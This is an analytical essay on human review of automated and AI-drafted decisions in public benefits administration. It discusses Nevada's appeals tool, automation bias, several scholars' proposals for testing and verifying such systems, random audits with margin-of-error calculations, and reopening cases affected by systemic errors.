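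Officials had promised to cut the average time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The five minutes cover only the software's part, and in 2026 the department added 10 to 30 minutes for review. Some simple cases take a referee only 10 minutes without the software, so the tool saves no time on those. In a three-hour case it could save about two and a half hours, but only if the referee can check the ruling in half an hour. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, argued that the tool would save time only if the review was cursory. That may be slightly too strict, because part of the three hours is spent typing, and a referee who has just conducted the hearing remembers much of the evidence.

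The contract required the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or did not use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The tool was in use by spring 2026, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent that criticises it.

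Whether 90 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on how often referees make mistakes without the tool. If referees working alone get 6 rulings in 100 wrong and the tool gets 10 wrong, claimants are better off only if referees correct more than 4 of the tool's 10 errors without adding errors to correct drafts. Amy Perez, a former federal official who worked on modernising unemployment systems, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only if they are at least as good as people. Testing on old appeals may not show whether a tool meets that standard, because if the testers counted the old ruling as the right answer, a tool that repeated the referee's mistakes would score well.

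Nevada's procedure also makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. A referee who agrees only has to sign, but one who makes a correction has to write more and face an inquiry into whether the referee or the tool was wrong. The department has good reason to investigate these discrepancies, since it could not otherwise improve the tool. According to press reports, officials using the Home Office's immigration enforcement tool must likewise explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. These reports still need checking against the tool's instructions. If they are right, officials there have the same incentive to agree with the tool as Polish caseworkers had.

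### Findings that a court will not reopen

A claimant who loses before a referee can eventually go to court, but a judge may not replace the referee's findings of fact with her own. Lawyers at Nevada Legal Services worried that a fact the software had invented could therefore survive an appeal.

An invented fact may be easier to challenge than feared, because American courts generally want some evidence behind a finding, and the transcript would contain none. The greater danger is that the software makes a plausible choice between two witnesses. In a hypothetical case, Walter Boyd, a hotel cook, testifies that his manager told him not to come back. The manager testifies that he resigned, which would normally disqualify him from benefits. The software drafts a ruling that accepts the manager's account and cites her testimony accurately. The referee had found Boyd believable, but she has twelve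 more drafts to review that afternoon and this one reads well, so she signs it. A court will probably let the finding stand because the manager's testimony supports it.

Judges defer to referees largely because referees see and hear the witnesses. A judge who has only the transcript cannot tell whether Boyd hesitated or whether the manager contradicted herself in tone as well as words. The software also had only the transcript, so if the referee merely approves its draft, the court defers to a finding based on no better evidence than the court has. The referee's presence at the hearing protects Boyd only if the referee compares the draft with what she saw and heard.

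### Reasons that came before the reasoning

The duty to give reasons lets the person affected find a mistake, and a draft by a language model may serve that purpose well, since it can cover more points than a tired official would and explain them in plain English. But writing reasons can also change the writer's mind. A referee who tries to explain in writing why she disbelieved Boyd may discover that she can't. If the model supplies both the result and the argument for it, she only has to decide whether the argument sounds acceptable, and there is usually an acceptable argument for either side of a disputed case.

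Pasquale argues that officials cannot delegate the duty to think about a case, even if a machine produces reasons that look sound. He rejects the comparison with a law clerk who drafts for a judge, because a clerk understands what losing an income means and applies legal reasoning to a world she knows. This part of his argument is debatable, since the clerk's sympathy does not help the claimant if the judge signs without reading, and officials have long signed other people's drafts and stock paragraphs. He is more convincing when he argues that the person with the legal power must have considered the claimant's actual case, whoever writes the text. A referee makes a draft's reasons her own by testing it against the evidence and agreeing with it. Approving the prose is not enough, though the signed ruling may be identical either way.

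Courts therefore lose a useful clue. A letter that never mentioned hardship would have helped Ruth Hallam in court. But a language model that can draw on the statute would almost certainly include a paragraph on hardship, perhaps even mentioning her adapted flat, which would improve the letter without making the official any more attentive.

Human drafting is also a poor standard. Poor explanations were the main reason for remands to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which kept many veterans waiting longer. Language models could probably reduce such defects substantially. But remands would then fall even if the decisions were no better, and an agency could mistake better writing for better judgement. Lawyers and judges also make new errors when they use the technology. Pasquale cites two US federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed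 invented quotations to defendants.

A ruling's written reasons reveal more about how the referee decided if she records whom she believed and what result follows before the software turns her notes into a ruling. The reasoning is then her own, although the software wrote the text. In Nevada, the software also recommends the result. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who has tested legal AI tools, warned that it could later be hard to establish where an error in such a ruling began. The department could at least keep the first draft with the signed version, so that a court could see what the referee had changed.

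## Proposals for making review work or replacing it

If Nevada keeps the first draft of every ruling, a judge may be able to trace where one error began, but the department still won't know whether its referees improve the drafts overall. Few agencies that promise human review know whether their own reviewers improve decisions. Some scholars want agencies to prove that review works before using a system, some want outputs that a reviewer can check, and some would compare the system with the officials it replaces. A random audit, in which other people decide a sample of cases from scratch, could supply much of the evidence these proposals need.

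### Forty-one policies

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Ten of the 41 concern American risk scores for criminal courts and child protection that Green chose because they were controversial, so the sample is not neutral. His main objection is that policymakers who call for oversight rarely cite evidence that people can provide it, which does not depend on these proportions.

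Green thinks most of the evidence shows that human reviewers cannot do the oversight asked of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently override risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong output more. Green traces the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

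The irony applies best to predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up. An official needs no special talent to look up whether Ruth Hallam earned 1,320 or 1,520 euros. Green himself cites a study from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many erroneous scores. His evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt reviewers who have only the program's data, and a weaker reason to doubt those who can obtain facts of their own.

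A larger body of research supports this. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination outperformed both only where the AI was not the stronger of the two. This is a demanding benchmark, since a team can do worse than its better member and still do better than officials working without software. Still, adding a reviewer to a good program may make its decisions worse, so an agency has to know how well each performs before it can tell whether review helps.

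Green's second objection to oversight policies is that they make flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that any score that does must be good enough for that purpose. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected. Wilson and colleagues call such reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

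These examples show how public bodies defend their tools, but not how many tools they would have dropped if they could not promise oversight. Michigan's agency asked for software that could run without staff, so it did not need that promise. The charge fits Australia's disability scheme better, because the government offered human oversight in an explanatory memorandum but left it out of the bill.

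### Proof before use

Green would replace the promise of human oversight with a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the agency justifies the system in writing. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency must establish how much discretion the decision requires and how far the system deserves trust. To be trusted, a system must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and be open to inspection. The tests should be stricter where errors do more harm.

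| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| System deserves trust | Mainly or only the system decides | Mainly or only people decide; the system helps where research shows a benefit |
| System does not deserve trust | Mainly or only people decide; the system helps where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

One decision can belong in both columns. Subtracting Ruth Hallam's care costs from her income requires no discretion, but waiving the limit for hardship does, so the grid is more useful if the agency applies it to each step of a decision.

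When people and software will work together, Green would require experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will use the tool. The agency could adopt the tool only if it improves their decisions and they can provide the oversight the agency expects of them. The agency would then have to publish its justification and get approval for it from the public or an elected body. The model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after discussion at a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

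A trial of this kind could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt with little effort. Officials could have taken a few hundred old files that contained payslips, calculated debts from averaged annual income, and compared them with the true debts. Public approval is a less certain safeguard. Australia's Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of papers that did not explain the averaging, and a city council also relies on what officials choose to tell it.

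The procedure targets systemic errors present when the system starts. It would not have caught the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments unless the agency had to justify the system again after each amendment, because Parliament changed the law after the software was in use. The procedure also takes time, and officials keep making their own mistakes in the meantime. If officials get 8 per cent of 100,000 decisions wrong each year and the software would get 5 per cent wrong, a year's delay produces 3,000 extra wrong decisions.

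A legislature would probably have to impose the procedure, since few agencies would volunteer for it. In 2022 Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted since, requires systems that people can effectively oversee, but does not require a benefits agency to run an experiment with its own staff. The Home Office's trial of asylum summaries came closer to the test Green proposes, but specialists removed the faulty summaries before decision-makers saw them, so the trial could not show whether decision-makers would notice the faults.

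### Outputs that a reviewer can check

Hannah Ruschemeier, a professor of public law, and her colleague Lukas Hondrich would keep the reviewer but change what she is given. Their paper *Bias through Verifiability* (2023) rejects the legal line between fully automated decisions, which Article 22 largely forbids, and decisions in which a program advises an official, which the law regulates much less. Both can deprive people of legal protection or equal treatment and lead an agency to break the law. The SCHUFA judgment, later the same year, narrowed this gap, but a score that merely influences an official still falls outside Article 22. A poster on their project, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* (2023), adds that automation bias has more effect when agencies use such systems widely, for example in administering benefits.

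For human involvement to be meaningful, they require at least that the reviewer can verify the output. They borrow a measure from medical software research that counts the steps a person needs to check a result, such as finding, converting and interpreting information. Checking Ruth Hallam's income takes few steps if the screen shows the payroll entry beside her payslips, but a reviewer must read the whole transcript of Selam's asylum interview to check that a summary omits nothing.

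The number of steps is one of three factors. The reviewer must also be able and inclined to check, and her working conditions must allow it. Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that these factors do not compensate for one another, so the weakest limits how well review works. Suppose an agency scores each from 0 to 10 and gives the software 9, the staff 9 and working conditions 2, because officials have four minutes per file. The average is almost 7, but on their account the agency should expect review to work only at the level of a 2. Better screens or more training would not help until officials had more time.

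A meta-analysis found that holding people accountable for how they reached a result worked better on easy tasks, while holding them accountable for the result itself worked better on difficult ones. An agency that disciplines staff for every wrong outcome may therefore get worse checking in its simple cases.

Verifiable outputs help most with errors that show in a single file. They can also expose a systemic error if the program lists its steps. An official who knows the statute and reads "care costs: not considered" under every claim has a good chance of noticing that the field is missing. But verifiability only helps her recognise an error. Even if Leo Marsh's assessor in Australia had understood every line of the aged care calculation, the assessor would have had no authority to give him level 5.

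Checking each of 100,000 decisions for ten minutes would take nearly 16,700 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Verification therefore saves money only where checking is much quicker than deciding, as it often is for a calculation but seldom for a judgement about who is telling the truth. Software designers and managers could do much of this without new legislation. Hondrich and Ruschemeier also mention, as untested possibilities, several levels of review, assessing systems before use, rotating staff and making proof easier for the people affected.

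### The officials whom the software would replace

Unlike the proposals above, which examine the software, *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) starts with the failings of officials. People forget, tire, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and judge others by race and sex. Groups suppress dissent, and their members leave the work to one another. Some of the paper's examples, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, have little to do with benefit claims, and Coglianese and Lai do not claim that AI would have prevented them. The estimates they give of what algorithms could do are more relevant. Judges who followed an algorithm in bail decisions might jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without any rise in crime, and inspectors who used one might find up to 600 per cent more water polluters. Researchers calculated both figures from models,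 not from actual use.

Under Coglianese and Lai's test, software need only be better than the present process, not perfect. Administrators should compare the two on accuracy, speed, cost, consistency, and their effects on the people directly concerned and on society. Before making that comparison, the agency needs enough money and expertise, a goal it can state with mathematical precision, plenty of relevant data, and data that fit the people to whom it will apply the system. Coglianese and Lai also think that the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* would generally permit fully automated decisions that reduced errors and costs, and might one day require them. Waiting for a human decision also does harm, and in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* they mention the US tax authority's backlog of as many as 35 million returns.

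Coglianese and Lai disagree with Green less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both sides want tests before use. Like Green, Coglianese and Lai would not automate an official's decision to waive a statutory limit for "hardship" as it stands, because such a statute does not state a goal with mathematical precision. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is thin. Green would then leave the decision with people, whereas Coglianese and Lai would not favor the existing process by default.

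Comparing officials with a program only by their average error rates can mislead. Suppose officials get 8,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, scattered evenly, and a program gets 5,000 wrong, all among the 10,000 people with care costs. The program makes fewer mistakes, but someone with care costs now has a 50 in 100 chance of a wrong decision instead of 8 in 100. Coglianese and Lai ask whether some users suffer disproportionately, so an agency that followed their advice would look at each group. They also point out that one correction to a program fixes it everywhere, while retraining thousands of officials is slow. That advantage depends on someone finding the error.

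Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm does not have to keep its present process. If officials now get more than 5 per cent of cases wrong but would get 4 per cent wrong with half the caseload, a program with a 5 per cent error rate is more accurate than the present process but less accurate than the same officials with fewer cases. Smaller caseloads might cost more than the program, and an agency that chose the program for that reason would have to admit that it was giving up accuracy to save money.

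To make such a comparison, managers have to measure their own staff as well as the software, and the staff may resist. Agencies that did this would learn about their staff's scattered errors of fact and judgement, which proposals aimed at software do not address.

### Is anyone entitled to a human decision?

Accuracy is only part of the case for software. Daly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* that software can also help tax authorities meet the demands of the rule of law. Authorities now score taxpayers for risk and are reluctant to explain the scores. Daly imagines that someone facing a fraud investigation would receive a letter explaining what legally counts as fraud, which factors the authority considered, and why it gave some of them more weight.

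Critics usually object that explanations of opaque models are after-the-fact reconstructions that cannot reveal the true reason for a result. Daly answers that nobody can see an official's true reasons either. An employer can hide a discriminatory motive behind a respectable one, and courts can only infer it from documents and cross-examination. The comparison is fair, and a program is in one respect easier to examine than an official, because an investigator can rerun it with a single fact changed. However, tax authorities keep quiet about their scores partly because they fear that people will game them, and better software will not remove that fear.

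Daly's other example is advice. Spain's VAT chatbot cut email traffic by 90 per cent, and people who get a quick answer can plan with the law in mind. Chatbots also give wrong answers, so he suggests that the law could bind the authority to what its chatbot says. Under a similar rule for automated letters, Mr Pintarich would have kept his settlement with the Australian tax office. The treasury would bear the cost of such mistakes, which would give the authority a good reason to prevent them.

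If software can make accurate decisions and give reasons for them, it is unclear why anyone should have a right to a human decision. In 2020, the American law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for such a right and proposed an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but follows the philosopher Reuben Binns in holding that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context.

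Another reply holds regardless of who decides more accurately. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, describe several ways power can be arbitrary: officials may act on whim, the people affected may have no means to contest a decision, the conduct may be unpredictable, or the outcome may be unfair in the particular case. A highly accurate system can still leave people unable to contest its decisions. Its designers, often outside contractors, may have made choices that used to belong to an official, while the citizen deals with an official who cannot explain them.

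Two agencies might each get 3 per cent of decisions wrong. At the first, the refusal letter states the rule, a tribunal can hear new evidence, and a named director answers for the program. At the second, nobody can say who chose the weights. Their accuracy scores would be equal, but a wrongly refused claimant has a remedy only at the first. The first agency will eventually be more accurate as well, because it can learn from the complaints it hears.

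This reply justifies a right to contest a decision before a person who can change it, and a duty on some identifiable person to answer for the rule. It does not justify a right to have a person make the first decision. An official issued Leo Marsh's decision, but she could do nothing for him. Nomsa, the South African applicant whose brother sent money for a child's shoes, would have gained more from a tribunal that could read his message than from a first-stage official who could not. But a right to contest protects only those who use it, and most people in these cases did not.

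### Deciding a sample afresh

In a random audit, the agency or an outside body draws a random sample of decisions, and people who have not seen the program's output decide them again. Random selection ensures that the sample includes people who never complained. Keeping the output from the auditors prevents automation bias, which can still affect someone who rereads a finished decision. Auditors must also be able to telephone the people concerned, because the file may be wrong. If they work only from Ruth Hallam's merged payroll record, they will reach the same wrong refusal.

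The sample can be small. If auditors find errors in a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a sample of 400 cases and an observed error rate of 8 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 5.3 and 10.7 per cent.

| Cases audited | Errors found at 8% | Margin (percentage points) | Likely range |
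|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5.3 | 2.7–13.3% |
| 400 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.3–10.7% |
| 1,600 | 128 | 1.3 | 6.7–9.3% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.5 | 7.5–8.5% |

Quadrupling the number of audited cases halves the margin of error. The agency's size hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is nearly as informative for a national benefits office as for a small one. At three hours a case, with two auditors working separately, 400 cases would take 2,400 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time. The second auditor is worth paying for because comparing the two shows how often careful people disagree. If they disagree about 6 per cent of the cases, much of an 8 per cent disagreement with the program reflects the difficulty of the cases rather than the program's mistakes.

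Four hundred cases are too few for some purposes. An agency can estimate its reviewers' catch rate only from the cases the program got wrong. If the program got 32 of the 400 wrong and reviewers corrected 16, the estimated catch rate is 50 per cent, with a margin of error of 17 percentage points either way. Rare systemic errors are also easy to miss. An error that affects one claimant in 200 has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 400 cases but only a 59 per cent chance of appearing at least twice, and a single instance looks like an isolated mistake. An error that affects one in 5,000 will probably not appear at all. Auditors can partly solve this by drawing extra cases from small groups, such as people with rare disabilities.

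An agency that has the program's output, the reviewer's decision and the auditors' result for each case can fill in the error formula that the Board of Veterans' Appeals could not. Auditors can find individual and systemic errors of fact and law, but only if they apply the statute. Auditors who worked from the policy manual would have approved income averaging. Errors of judgement are harder to find, because a second opinion on hardship may be no better than the first.

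Parts of the idea are in use. The DWP audits random claims for its statistics and hides risk ratings from the staff who check requests for advances. The Fribourg caseworkers recorded their own estimate before seeing a forecast, and Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision first improved how people used an algorithm. American states have long re-examined a random sample of food stamp cases every month, and federal reviewers check some of them again, although these reviewers know what the agency decided.

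The food stamp reviews also show why the agency should not audit itself alone. A high error rate can cost a state money, and in 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased the reviews. A national audit office or an ombudsman has less to lose from a bad result, but legislators would have to give it access to the program and the files. Randomly selected claimants would also have to answer questions through no fault of their own, so the auditors should never suspend a payment while they wait for a reply.

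### Reopening every affected case

Auditors who find that a program has no field for care costs learn that it has mishandled every claim that included them, whereas they learn nothing about the next file when they find that an official forgot one claimant's receipts. Suppose they find 3 cases of the program's error among 400 decisions, which suggests about 750 among 100,000. If the agency corrects only the decisions that people appeal, and 7 per cent of those affected appeal, as in Michigan, it corrects about 52 and leaves nearly 700 in place that it has reason to believe are wrong.

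Agencies usually justify leaving unappealed errors uncorrected by citing finality, since people need to be able to treat a decision as settled and courts cannot rehear everything. But an appeal deadline is fair when the person could have discovered the mistake in time, and hardly anyone can discover a systemic error from a decision letter. The agency also has little claim to rely on money it withheld unlawfully. If it pays only those who appealed, it treats two people with the same facts and the same right to the benefit differently because one of them found a lawyer. The Australian department running Robodebt treated people this way for years.

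Everyone affected should have their case reopened and decided again under the right rule, though the new decision may still go against them. Some Michigan claimants still owed money after a reversal, and some of the Australian job seekers might have lost their payments anyway. While it reconsiders a case, the agency should also stop collecting the debt, which Michigan did not reliably do.

The duty should apply only where it favours the citizen. Reopening the fraud penalties that Michigan's software set too low, for example, would mean sending people new bills for the agency's mistake. An exception for people who obtained money by deception, as in German law, would be fair.

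The cost of finding the affected cases depends on the kind of error. If a program used the wrong weight, the agency can rerun it and compare the results. If the program never collected a relevant fact, the agency has to ask the claimants. The DWP has to go through nearly eight cases for each one it expects to correct in its search for carers it wrongly recorded as overpaid. Arrears can cost far more than the search. A legislature may reasonably cap them, as Germany does at four years, but it should not set a stricter limit for an error that affected the whole country than for one that affected a single person.

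Agencies have reopened decisions on this scale, but mostly because someone sued, as in Michigan and over Robodebt. The department responsible for Australia's job seeker system has agreed to prepare for corrections of this size, but so far it has invited people to claim compensation. A statutory duty to reopen would let an ombudsman, an auditor or a single successful appellant start the process. To comply, an agency would have to keep the program version and the facts used for each decision.
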